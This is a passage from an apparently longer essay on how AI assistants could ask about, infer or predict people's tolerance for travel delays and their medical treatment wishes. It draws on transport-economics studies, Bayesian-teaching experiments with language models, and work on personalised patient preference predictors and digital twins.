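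The shape of the travel-time distribution also matters in practice. Fosgerau and Karlström used minute-by-minute travel times on 11 kilometres of a congested road into Copenhagen, recorded on weekdays between 6 am and 10 pm over almost four months in 2007. Very long delays were more common than a bell curve would predict. For a traveller who does best by accepting a 5% chance of being late, H, which scales the cost of uncertainty, was 0.142, compared with 0.103 for a bell curve. An assistant that assumed a bell curve would therefore underestimate that cost by more than a quarter. Uncertainty accounted for about 15% of the total time cost on this road.

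Their result assumes that the traveller can leave at any moment, so it doesn't hold for buses, trains or flights. Suppose Dina takes an hourly bus with the same delays, and two buses suit her. The earlier one leaves a 90-minute buffer and the later one leaves 30 minutes. The earlier bus is better if a late minute is more than about 13 times as bad for her as an early one. Neither bus gives her a 46-minute or a 78-minute buffer, so the assistant only needs to know whether her ratio is above or below about 13.

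### Why a missed flight is different

The buffer rule assumes that each late minute is equally bad, but a passenger who reaches an airport gate one minute after it closes loses as much as one who reaches it half an hour after. Carrion and Levinson (2012), in *Value of travel time reliability*, describe models with a fixed penalty for any lateness, but they report that researchers often leave it out because the sudden jump is inconvenient for their mathematical methods. Fosgerau and Karlström also leave it out.

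Let M be the number of minutes of waiting that would be as bad as missing the flight. Leaving a minute earlier now helps only if that particular minute makes the difference between catching the flight and missing it. With exponential delays that average a minutes, the probability of this is about p/a. The extra minute adds to the traveller's wait if he would have caught the flight anyway, which has probability 1 − p. The two sides balance when:

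p × M / a = 1 − p, which gives p = a / (a + M)

Suppose missing the flight is as bad for the traveller as waiting 480 minutes (eight hours). If delays average 20 minutes, he should accept a 20/500, or 4%, chance of missing it, which requires a 64-minute buffer. If they average 40 minutes, he should accept a 40/520, or 7.7%, chance, which requires a 103-minute buffer. He should accept more risk when delays are less predictable because removing each percentage point of risk takes more waiting. Under the buffer rule, the best chance of being late would have been the same in both cases.

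An assistant should ask a traveller how bad it would be to miss his flight, which does not depend on the traffic, and calculate for itself what risk of missing it he should take. If it asked him what risk he is willing to take, the right answer would depend on the delays he faces. A traveller who says "4%" for a quiet Tuesday should not give the same answer for the Friday before a holiday.

### Choosing between two connections

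A connecting flight raises the same problem, but with only a few options. Suppose two itineraries have the same fare. The one with a short layover carries a 12% chance of missing the second flight, while the one with a long layover carries a 1% chance and adds two hours of waiting. The long layover lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, so it is better if missing the flight is worse for the traveller than about 18.2 hours of waiting (2 ÷ 0.11).

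The forecast then shows a storm moving towards the hub, which raises the short layover's risk to 25%. If the long layover's risk stays at 1%, the threshold falls to 2/0.24, or 8.3 hours.

| Chance of a miss with the short layover | The long layover is better if a miss is as bad as more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50 hours of waiting |
| 12% | 18.2 hours |
| 25% | 8.3 hours |
| 40% | 5.1 hours |

A holidaymaker who considers a missed connection as bad as losing five hours should take the short layover, whether the chance of missing the connection is 12% or 25%. A wedding guest who puts the loss at 100 hours should take the long layover in either case. A consultant who would lose half a day's work puts it at 12 hours, so she should take the short layover in good weather and the long one if the storm is coming. What the assistant needs to ask therefore depends on the forecast, which determines which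 travellers are close to the threshold between the two layovers.

An AI assistant could ask, "Would you add two hours to your trip to avoid a one-in-nine chance of missing your connection?" The traveller actually faces this choice, so the answer also reflects how they feel about taking a risk. The assistant probably shouldn't ask anyone to imagine 18 hours in an airport, since the eighteenth hour may be much worse than the second.

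If the consultant says no and the storm then appears, the assistant can conclude only that her threshold is below 18.2 hours, and it has to ask her again, this time about one trip in four. If it had asked her for a number and she had said 12 hours, it could have changed its recommendation without another question. An exact number was no more useful than a yes or no to a well-chosen question in Clara's case, but it is more useful when the forecast may change before the traveller has to decide.

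If the fares differ, the assistant also has to convert money into hours. Suppose the long layover costs 30 euros more. If a traveller would pay 20 euros to avoid an hour of waiting, the extra cost equals another hour and a half of waiting, and at the original 12% risk the threshold rises from 18.2 to 31.8 hours. If they would pay 60 euros, it equals half an hour and the threshold rises to 22.7 hours. Only travellers whose rating of a miss falls between these two thresholds need to answer both questions precisely.

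### What people will pay to save time

Transport researchers have often estimated the value of an hour saved on travel, mostly for commuters. In the basic economic model, someone who can freely choose their working hours could spend that hour earning money, so it is worth their wage after tax. It is worth less if they prefer travelling to working, and more if they prefer working. *Valuation of Travel Time* (Small, 2012) reports that commuters typically value an hour at about half their gross wage. The value tends to be highest for business trips and lowest for leisure trips, and it rises with income, but less than proportionally.

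An assistant could use half the hourly wage as a first guess at the value of an hour of a traveller's time, but individual travellers vary widely around it. Small and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that unexplained differences in the value of time were several times larger than those explained by measured variables such as income and gender. Better data might explain more of the variation, but a traveller's salary is a weak substitute for asking. Small's review covers only surface travel, so half the wage may not be a good guess for time spent in an airport.

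Someone rushing to catch a plane may seem to value every minute extremely highly. Small says this presumably comes from the importance of arriving on time. If a traveller pays 60 euros for a taxi that saves 20 minutes on the way to a flight, they may be paying to avoid missing it, so the assistant should not conclude that they would pay 180 euros to shorten a layover by an hour.

### Why estimates of the value of reliability differ so much

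Researchers often summarise the value of predictable travel with the reliability ratio. This is what a traveller would pay to reduce the standard deviation of travel time by one minute, divided by what they would pay to reduce the average travel time by one minute. At a ratio of 1, a ten-minute cut in the standard deviation is worth as much to the traveller as a ten-minute cut in the average.

Carrion and Levinson collected 68 estimates from 17 studies. The studies' average ratios ranged from 0.10 to 2.51, so the same ten-minute cut could be worth as much as one minute of travel time or as much as 25. They tested whether the region, the time of day, the kind of choice or the source of the data explained the differences. These factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and Carrion and Levinson call the result inconclusive. To compare the studies, they had to convert different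 measures of unreliability into standard deviations by assuming that travel times follow a bell curve. On a road like the one in Copenhagen, that assumption could produce some of the differences.

Fosgerau and Karlström's formula gives another reason to expect a wide spread. The reliability ratio is (e + l) × H / t, so it depends on the road as well as the traveller. Suppose that, for one traveller, a minute of travel is twice as bad as a minute of waiting, and a minute of lateness is 19 times as bad as a minute of waiting. Their ratio would be 1.42 on the Copenhagen road but 1.03 on a road where travel times followed a bell curve. An assistant should therefore store how bad being early, being late and missing a flight are for the traveller, and recalculate the value of reliability for each trip.

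People also differ in how much they mind arriving late or early. Carrion and Levinson cite a 1999 study by Small and colleagues in which travellers with children minded being late more than those without, and travellers on lower incomes minded being early less than those on higher incomes. In a 2010 study by Li and colleagues, people who were not commuting valued both travel time and reliability less than commuters did, but they had a higher reliability ratio, meaning they valued reliability more relative to travel time.

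The way researchers present the choice may also affect the estimates. The lowest of the study averages, 0.10, came from a survey by Hollander that showed each trip's departure and arrival times at the ends of vertical bars. Tseng and colleagues later interviewed people about several survey designs and advised against this one. Most interviewees preferred and understood a format that gives the average travel time and lists five equally likely arrival times. An assistant could copy this format: "On five trips like this, you would arrive 10 minutes early, 5 minutes early, on time, 5 minutes late and 20 minutes late." A traveller can compare two such lists without knowing what a standard deviation is.

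### Attitudes to risk and the reliability premium

The buffer rule assumes that the tenth late minute is as bad as the first and that uncertainty does no harm apart from making people early or late. These assumptions don't hold for some travellers. Suppose one route always takes 60 minutes and another takes either 40 or 80, with equal probability. A traveller who cares only about the average will be indifferent between them. A risk-averse traveller will prefer the first, and a risk-seeking one the second.

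In *Reliability premium* (January 2026), Zang, Batley and colleagues measure a traveller's attitude to risk in minutes. The reliability premium is the most time beyond the average that a traveller would accept in exchange for knowing exactly how long the trip will take. If someone likes a trip that always takes 66 minutes exactly as much as one that is equally likely to take 40 or 80, their premium is six minutes, because the uncertain trip averages 60. The premium is positive for risk-averse travellers, zero for risk-neutral ones and negative for risk-seeking ones. The definition works for any utility function, so a researcher does not have to assume how the traveller feels about risk.

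The premium has an advantage for an assistant, which can ask a traveller, "Would you accept a trip that always takes 66 minutes?" Zang and colleagues suggest that such questions may be easier to understand than the usual ones about variability. This is plausible, but they assume preferences in their examples and do not test the questions on travellers.

For example, a university bus in Shanghai leaves at 6:40 and has to arrive by 7:45. The trip took 57 minutes on average, according to GPS records. The table shows the premium for passengers who differ in how bad being late is for them. It describes each passenger by the chance of being late that would be best for them if they could choose when to leave.

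| Best chance of being late for the passenger | Reliability premium |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.95 minutes |
| 10% | 7.89 minutes |
| 5% | 15.78 minutes |
| 1% | 78.90 minutes |

Zang and colleagues conclude from the jump between 5% and 1% that pursuing punctuality whatever the sacrifice is inefficient. But much of the jump occurs because the bus leaves at 6:40 in every row. At a fixed departure time, the premium is proportional to e + l, which is five times as high for the last passenger as for the one before. Someone who could leave earlier would avoid much of that premium. With Dina's exponential delays, lowering the best chance of being late from 5% to 1% raises the total burden of uncertainty from the equivalent of 60 minutes of waiting to 92, an increase of about half.

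The premium therefore applies to one person on one trip under one timetable. Like the reliability ratio, it would be a poor number to save in a traveller's profile and reuse for a flight. The question about a trip with no uncertainty is still useful as a check. If a traveller's answer is far from the premium the assistant calculates from how much they mind being early or late, they may dislike uncertainty for a reason the model leaves out.

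### Plans that change after a delay

So far the traveller has chosen once and accepted whatever happened. Real trips often allow a second decision, and this can change which question matters at booking.

For the connection with a 12% chance of a miss, suppose the first flight runs late 20% of the time and the traveller learns before boarding whether it is late. The chance of missing the connection is 52% if the first flight is late and 2% if it is on time, which gives the original 12% overall (0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.12). Suppose also that when the first flight is late, the traveller can switch without charge to a direct flight that arrives four hours later than planned, and that each of those hours is as bad as an hour of waiting.

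The assistant should start with the later decision and work backwards. If the first flight is late, staying on it has an expected loss of 0.52 × M and switching means waiting four hours, so switching is better if a miss is worse than 7.7 hours of waiting.

The assistant can then compare the two layovers again for a traveller who would switch. If a miss is as bad as M hours of waiting, the short layover has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 + 0.016M, or 0.8 + 0.016M hours, and the long layover has an expected loss of 2 + 0.01M hours. The long layover is better only if a miss is worse than 200 hours of waiting. Without the chance to switch, the threshold was 18.2 hours.

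The wedding guest, who rates a missed connection as bad as 100 hours of waiting, should now book the short layover and switch if the first flight is late. Almost no travellers need to be asked anything at booking. The assistant can wait until the first flight is late, which happens on one trip in five, and then ask whether missing the connection would be worse than about eight hours of waiting. This depends on the traveller being able to switch for free, so the terms of the ticket can matter as much as the delay forecast.

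The number of possible plans grows extremely fast as stages are added. Benabbou and Perny describe a method for these problems in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*. They represent the problem as a decision tree whose branches are either choices or chance events with known probabilities. Their program starts with the last choices and works back to the first. At each choice, it removes options that could not be best for anyone whose preferences fit the answers so far. If the remaining options could still differ too much in value, it asks a question.

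Each question is a bound query, which asks the person to compare an outcome with a gamble. The program picks the outcome whose utility is most uncertain and sets the gamble's odds to cut that utility's possible range in half. It repeats this until the maximum regret at that choice is below a limit, then keeps one option and moves back a stage. The limit for each choice is the total regret the designer will tolerate, divided by the largest number of choices the person could face in a row, so the losses can never add up to more than that total.

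In a small example with eight possible plans, the program needed to ask only one question. It first ruled out five plans because each was worse than some alternative for anyone who prefers larger outcomes to smaller ones. The traveller's answer then settled the choice among the other three.

Benabbou and Perny also tested the method on much larger trees with simulated people. The largest had nine rounds of choices and 2^511 possible plans. With a maximum regret of 0.1, the program found a plan in about 65 seconds and asked 23 questions on average.

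They compared it with a simpler program that finds every plan that could be best for someone before asking any questions. On trees with six rounds of choices and a maximum regret of 0.05, the simpler program took about 35 minutes, while theirs took just over a second. But theirs asked 22 questions on average instead of 12, because it has to settle choices late in the tree that the person might never face under the best overall plan.

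For most trips, the simpler program is probably the better option. On the smallest trees in the test, with four rounds of choices and a maximum regret of 0.1, it took less than a second and asked seven questions instead of 12. Sparing a traveller five questions is worth the extra computing time, which they would hardly notice. Asking while solving makes more sense for journeys with many stages or long courses of medical treatment, where listing all the plans worth considering first could take hours.

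The tests do not show how well either program would work with real travellers, because the simulated people always answered correctly and each outcome was a single number, such as an amount of money. A delayed traveller may have to weigh a late arrival against a night in a hotel and a lost booking, so the assistant would also need to learn how these combine.

### Language models and tolerance for lateness

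A language model that plans trips has to predict how people react to uncertain delays and also find out how much a particular traveller minds them. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) study the prediction task in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*. They have language models act as travellers choosing between routes with uncertain travel times, then compare the choices with cumulative prospect theory. According to this theory, people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. Han and colleagues report that the models reproduced these biases.

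The prompts for these simulated travellers already contain most of what a travel assistant would have to find out. Each profile includes the traveller's attitude to risk, the purpose of the trip, and how early or late they are willing to arrive. The prompts also specify how attitudes to risk should affect the choice, with cautious travellers expected to favour the more predictable route. A model that chooses this route when playing a cautious traveller is therefore partly following instructions. The study is evidence that models can act on a stated tolerance for lateness, but not that they can find out what a traveller's tolerance is.

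A test of that second ability would have to leave out of the prompt how much the traveller minds missing a connection. An evaluator could simulate two travellers who make the same request, but one considers a missed connection as bad as five hours of waiting and the other as bad as 100. If the short layover carries a 12% risk of a missed connection and neither traveller can switch flights, a good assistant would ask a question that distinguishes them and then recommend different layovers. The evaluator could add the consultant, who considers a missed connection as bad as 12 hours of waiting, raise the risk to 25% after the booking, and check whether the assistant changes its advice to her but not to the other two. Checking only that an itinerary is possible and within budget would not catch a wrong recommendation, since both layovers would pass.

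## The case for predicting preferences from choices, records and conversation

The prenatal program needed up to 16 questions, and it works only for patients who can answer them. Some of the hardest medical decisions concern people who can't, because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Travellers can answer, but few want an interview before every booking. The second view is that an assistant should start from existing evidence.

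Past choices have an advantage over answers because a traveller who pays 150 euros to save three hours gives up the money, while one who only tells an interviewer that she would pay it does not. Prediction can also be combined with asking. The prenatal program started with a prior based on other women's utilities, then used questions to correct that prediction.

### What a past booking reveals

Suppose Emil (also fictitious) is either price-driven or time-driven, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. Offered a cheap slow flight and a dearer fast one, a time-driven traveller picks the fast one with probability 0.8 and a price-driven traveller with probability 0.2. Emil picks the fast one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that he is time-driven:

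P(time-driven | fast flight) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If he makes the same choice on a second trip, the 0.80 becomes the new prior:

(0.80 × 0.8) / (0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2) = 0.94

Suppose an hour saved is worth 60 euros to Emil if he is time-driven and 15 euros if he is price-driven. On his next trip, the faster flight saves three hours and costs 150 euros more, so it is worth taking if he values an hour at more than 50 euros. Before his first booking, the assistant's average estimate was 37.50 euros, so it would have recommended the slower flight. The estimate rises to 51 euros after one booking and about 57 after two, so the assistant now recommends the faster flight, without having asked him anything.

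But both bookings were business trips that Emil's employer paid for, and now he is planning a family holiday with his own money. A price-driven traveller also has good reason to take the fast flight when someone else is paying, so suppose he too would choose it with probability 0.8. The two bookings then fit both types equally well, and the probability that Emil is price-driven should still be 0.50. The assistant nonetheless recommends the fast flight with 94% confidence. If Emil is price-driven, he pays 150 euros to save three hours that are worth 45 euros to him.

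More bookings of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Suppose the assistant allows a 50% chance that an employer pays for all of Emil's trips. The probability that he is time-driven then rises to 0.62 after one fast flight and 0.65 after two, but no number of fast flights can raise it above two-thirds, because a price-driven traveler whose employer pays would build up the same record. Asking who paid would raise the probability to 0.94 if Emil did, or return it to 0.50 if his employer did.

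The same problem arises with the traveller who took an expensive taxi to catch a plane, since he may have paid to avoid missing the flight rather than to save time. A choice is evidence about a person's values only if we also know the situation they made it in, and booking records often leave that out.

### Teaching language models to learn from choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can make inferences like the one about Emil. In each of five rounds, a simulated user and an assistant see three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one and then learns which flight the user preferred, but it never sees the user's underlying preferences.

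For each feature, a user strongly or weakly prefers high values, strongly or weakly prefers low values, or has no preference. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and always chooses the flight with the highest total. Some of the 624 possible users like long or expensive flights.

Qiu and colleagues compared the language models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each round it rules out those who would have chosen a different flight, and it bases its next recommendation on the rest.

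In one round, for example, the user can choose a 10-hour flight with two stops for $100, a 7-hour flight with one stop for $370 or a nonstop flight of under four and a half hours for $750. Someone who picks the nonstop flight may care about duration or about stops, or may be one of the users who like high prices. The assistant would learn more from a later choice between two flights that differ only in stops than from another choice in which everything varies.

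After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. The ideal assistant predicted 58% of the user's choices after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after one round and again after five. The best model without special training, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. The models did not improve meaningfully when they were asked to reason step by step or given 30 rounds.

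The researchers then trained three small models further on conversations with the simulated users. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it made the ideal assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | No extra training | Trained on the user's true choices | Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses |
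|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learn more from an ideal assistant's guesses than from correct answers. Qiu and colleagues hypothesized that the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. Suppose, for example, that 100 users all choose the nonstop flight in the first round, and in the second round 60 of them want the cheapest flight and 40 want the earliest. A model trained on their true choices gets two different answers for the same evidence. The ideal assistant recommends the cheapest flight to all 100, so a model that imitates it can more easily learn how the evidence leads to the recommendation.

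The training also helped with tasks it had not covered. Gemma's accuracy in recommending hotels was 37% without extra training, 53% after training on true flight choices and 66% after training on the ideal assistant's guesses. In a simulated online shop with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The shop result is more impressive because nobody could easily write an exact Bayesian program for that task.

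Qiu and colleagues also had the user ask the models to rate his preferences, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" Calculating the recommendation from these ratings generally worked better than asking the model for a flight directly. This matters for a real assistant because a user can correct the ratings. If Emil's assistant told him that price seemed to matter little to him, he could mention his employer.

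In a test with real people, 500 participants each stated their preferences for the four features and then chose from five sets of flights. Every assistant was much less accurate than with simulated users, because participants' choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The specially trained models still improved from round to round, and those trained on the ideal assistant's guesses again did better than those trained on true choices. The exact Bayesian program, which is built on the assumption that users always follow their preferences, did worse than the language models trained to imitate it.

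The untrained models did surprisingly well with the human participants from the start but still did not improve. Most people have predictable tastes in flights, such as a preference for low prices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption works for many travellers but not for those with unusual tastes, whom an assistant most needs to learn about. An evaluation that reports only average accuracy can therefore make a model look as though it has learned individual travellers' preferences when it is relying on what most people like.

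### What the trained models represent internally

A model could imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations without estimating the user's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked for such an estimate inside Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly the Gemma versions. The model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses matched that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the model trained on true choices matched it 69% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the ideal assistant, which often fails to predict the user's choice.

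The first model's errors also tended to be smaller than those of the model trained on true choices. When the first model departed from the ideal assistant's recommendation, it gave an average probability of 52% to that assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The other model gave them 48% and 26%.

To find out what the models represented, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models. The estimate from the model that had imitated the ideal assistant was closer to that assistant's own. They found almost no such signal in the original model.

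A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also inserted the pattern for a strong liking or dislike of one feature, such as price, into the model's internal activity. They then checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the ideal assistant's would have. The model trained on guesses scored 77%, where chance was 50%. The model trained on true choices scored 52%, so it apparently made little use of the preferences it represented. Inserting random activity of the same size hardly changed the recommendations.

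In a last test, the researchers used an outside program to calculate the best flight from the preferences they had read from each model. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only 2 percentage points for the model trained on guesses but by 9 points for the other. The first model's remaining errors came mainly from its estimate of the user, so it needs better evidence about the person. The second had learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations, so it might improve if a separate program made the final calculation.

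The flight task leaves out much of what makes travel advice hard. Each simulated user has fixed preferences and values each feature of a flight separately, so no user minds landing late only when the buses have stopped. Flights are never delayed, so an assistant can learn from the task how a traveller trades price against duration, but not how much they would mind a missed connection. To learn that from bookings, it would need to see choices between itineraries with different risks and know what the traveller believed about those risks. Someone who books a 50-minute connection may be willing to accept a 15% chance of missing it, or may not know the chance is that high.

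The models are also old, and Qiu and colleagues could retrain only small ones. They leave open whether larger models, or those built to reason in words, would benefit from retraining. The low scores of the untrained models are therefore weak evidence about the assistants people use now. The comparison between the two training methods is more likely to hold for newer models, because it held for all three model families.

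### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient loses the capacity to decide, a surrogate usually decides for them. The prevailing standard, known as substituted judgment, requires the surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, so the surrogate must predict the patient's choice. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that surrogates misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, whereas random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time.

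Surrogates also find the task distressing. The journalist Kusterbeck writes that they feel responsible for the patient's death if they stop treatment, and feel bad about the burdensome care if they continue it.

A surrogate may also decide by their own values instead of the patient's. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older patients and recommended what a surrogate should choose. When patients had left written instructions asking for life-sustaining treatment, 66.3% of recommendations followed them for patients without dementia, but only 41.0% did for patients with it. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) links the difference to respondents' own values and their assumptions about life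 with dementia. The patients were imaginary, so the survey doesn't measure surrogates' accuracy, but it suggests that people deciding for a patient often don't follow even clear instructions.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor to improve on these guesses. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age and sex. When a patient could no longer decide, the predictor would estimate the patient's choice from the answers of similar people.

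Such a predictor can be only as accurate as those facts allow. If 70% of people with a patient's characteristics would refuse a ventilator, the program should predict refusal for everyone in that group, and it will be wrong about 30% of them. That might still match or beat the average surrogate's accuracy. But the program would be wrong about everyone whose wishes are unusual for their group, while a surrogate who knows the patient might notice that the patient's wishes are unusual.

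### The autonomy objection and the personalised predictor

Critics objected that even an accurate predictor of this kind would fail to respect the patient. They valued substituted judgment because it lets people's own values continue to govern their lives after they can no longer speak for themselves. A statistic about other people of the same age contains none of the patient's values or reasons, so a correct prediction would not be based on why the patient would have wanted that choice.

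In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their answer to this objection, a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would adapt a language model to one patient, using the patient's own writing or other data about them. If a man had often written that he would hate to depend on his daughter, a P4 might predict that he would refuse long-term dialysis, even if most men his age would accept it. Rid and Wendler are co-authors of the paper.

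Using personal data resolves the complaint that the evidence is about other people, but doesn't fully resolve the complaint about reasons. A model could predict the man's refusal of dialysis from his fear of dependence, or from some feature of his writing style that happens to go with refusing it, and the output would look the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues' work on flights shows how researchers might begin to distinguish these cases, but nobody can yet do so routinely for a model of a patient's values.

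Earp and colleagues' comparison with surrogates is more persuasive. People can also give inconsistent answers and react to the wording of a question, the faults that critics point out in language models. When a patient has left no clear instructions, every method has to guess, so a P4 can be worth consulting without being certain, and the sensible test is which method guesses best.

The paper also describes a proposal by Ballantyne and Style that goes further towards meeting the objection. A P4 could draft written instructions for someone who is still able to decide. That person could then correct any wrong predictions before they did harm, and approve the instructions as their own. However, this helps only people who plan ahead, and many patients who need a surrogate have not done so.

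Marchegiani (2026), in *Proposing a Better AI-Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences*, argues that P4s are either unhelpful or unnecessary. The data certainly present a difficulty. A patient who wrote at length about end-of-life treatment may have left enough for a relative to go on, while one who wrote only about football and work has given the model little evidence about whether they would want a ventilator. A P4 would be most useful between these extremes, for patients whose values show in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. Research would have to establish how many such patients there are.

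An accurate P4 could also be hard to overrule. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might feel morally or legally bound by its prediction, even if they believed another treatment was better for the patient. Even if a hospital called the prediction advisory, a daughter who overrode a predictor with a good record would still have to explain why. This seems a reason to decide in advance how much weight a prediction should have, rather than to prefer less accurate guesses.

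### How accurate the medical predictors are

Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who can no longer decide, because the patient may die or be changed by the illness. Researchers therefore test predictors on people who can still decide. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask what treatment the person would want, and compare the answer with the prediction.

Starke and Jox, two of the P4's critics, helped build an early personalised predictor. Earp and colleagues report that it was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers consider at least as good as typical surrogates. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices* gives a similar figure of 70.5% for GPT-4, which predicted simulated patients' choices between treatments after seeing samples of their earlier choices. In a separate experiment, GPT-4's accuracy was 53% with five sample questions and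 64% with ten, and more questions did not improve it.

The patients in that kind of test had similar preferences. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences* that it remains unclear whether language models can predict individual choices when patients differ. That case matters most because when nearly all patients prefer the same treatment, a predictor can score well by learning the average, but is hardly needed.

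*Who Gets the Kidney* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models can learn a person's preferences from a few choices. Its researchers showed models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a donated kidney, then had them predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement in the predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when respondents had to choose one of the patients, and 76% when they could also decline to choose, so the examples contained plenty of information that the language models failed to use. Qiu and colleagues' untrained models had the same problem when predicting flight choices.

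Sim and colleagues found much higher agreement when people trained a system themselves. Fifteen adults aged 40 or over used ACPAgent, a prototype based on GPT-4o, to prepare for decisions about resuscitation. They stated their preferences, then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to an illness with only weeks left to live and relatives who disagreed. Its answers matched the user's on 86.7% of the decisions. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites this result and presents a system that would show patients which values drive each recommendation and where those values conflict. This brings prediction close to the third view, that people form their values partly while deciding.

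The 86.7% is encouraging but hard to compare with the accuracy of surrogates. The participants had just told the system what they wanted, whereas a surrogate often has to rely on old conversations. Some of the scenarios may also have been easy. A system that always recommended resuscitation for the treatable infection and never for the patient with weeks to live might match many people's preferences without using any information about them.

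A more useful test would compare how well the system alone, surrogates alone, and surrogates using the system predict the same patients' choices. The last result matters most in practice, because Earp and colleagues intend the P4 to help surrogates decide.

Surrogates who see an accurate system's predictions will not necessarily be accurate themselves. Suppose a system predicts 80 out of 100 choices correctly, surrogates alone predict 65, and surrogates who have seen the system's predictions get 70 right. The surrogates with help must have been wrong on at least ten choices that the system predicted correctly.

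Surrogates might reject good advice because they trust their own knowledge of the patient more than a program's, which would be natural after decades of marriage. Or they might believe the prediction but be unable to bring themselves to act on it. The second explanation is plausible because many respondents in the dementia survey recommended against life-sustaining treatment even when the patient had requested it in writing. A surrogate who doubts the system may need to see how accurate it has been or which of the patient's own words led to the prediction, while one who can't bring themselves to act may need to talk with a doctor. A study could distinguish these explanations by asking surrogates what they think the patient would want and, separately, what they would choose. It would need far more people than the 15 who used ACPAgent, since a gain of five correct answers in 100 could easily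 be chance.

### Behaviour logs and simulated personas

An assistant that handles someone's bookings and messages sees searches, cancellations and complaints as well as purchases, which is far more evidence than any of these tests used. But it also influences the choices it observes. Suppose it always lists the fast flight first, and half the time Emil takes the first flight without comparing it with the others. Even if he pays for himself, he will then choose the fast flight 60% of the time if he is price-driven and 90% of the time if he is time-driven. One such booking should raise the probability that he is time-driven from 50% to only 60%, rather than to the 80% that would be correct if the order of the list had no effect. An assistant that ignores its own influence will become too confident that he is time-driven, list more fast flights and then treat his bookings as confirmation.

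Logs also raise privacy concerns, and Earp and colleagues note the worry that social media may not reflect a person's authentic values. People write posts for an audience, and a post about living life to the full doesn't show whether its writer would want to be resuscitated.

Another way to use a person's data is to give it to a language model and have the model answer as that person. This is called a digital twin. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which models based on interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. A larger test by researchers at Columbia University had much less favourable results. They built twins of about 1,800 people, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities and economic preferences, and compared the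 twins' answers with the people's own on 164 new outcomes.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟*, twins given all the data scored 0.748 for similarity to the real answers, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The demographic facts raised the score only slightly, and adding hundreds of answers raised it by almost nothing more. A high score can therefore come mostly from knowing how people in general answer. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they represent.

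The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, making people look more alike than they are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that on average the twins were poor at predicting what people wanted from a job and underestimated how much people cared about career development. Too little variation is a serious fault in a prior, because an assistant that believes nearly all patients feel the same way about living with pain will conclude that asking Clara is pointless. The same would happen if it had learned from a narrow sample of patients.

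Personas can also lead an assistant to repeat the mistake about Emil's employer. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* (2026) estimates how much language models would pay for features by having them choose between options. The larger models gave meaningful values, but they tended to overestimate what people would pay, especially when the prompt gave the model a business persona or the choices included expensive options. The values were closer to those of real people when the prompt said the user had preferred cheaper options in the past. An assistant that knows Emil mainly as a business traveller may therefore overestimate at first what he would spend on his family's holiday. A few bookings he paid for himself would probably improve that estimate more than a longer description of his job.

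## The case for helping people work out their values before choosing

Someone who has never had an operation or missed a connection may form their preferences only while comparing the options. Asking them what they prefer and predicting their answer both assume that they already have an answer. On the third view, an assistant should help with the comparison and leave the choice to the person.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

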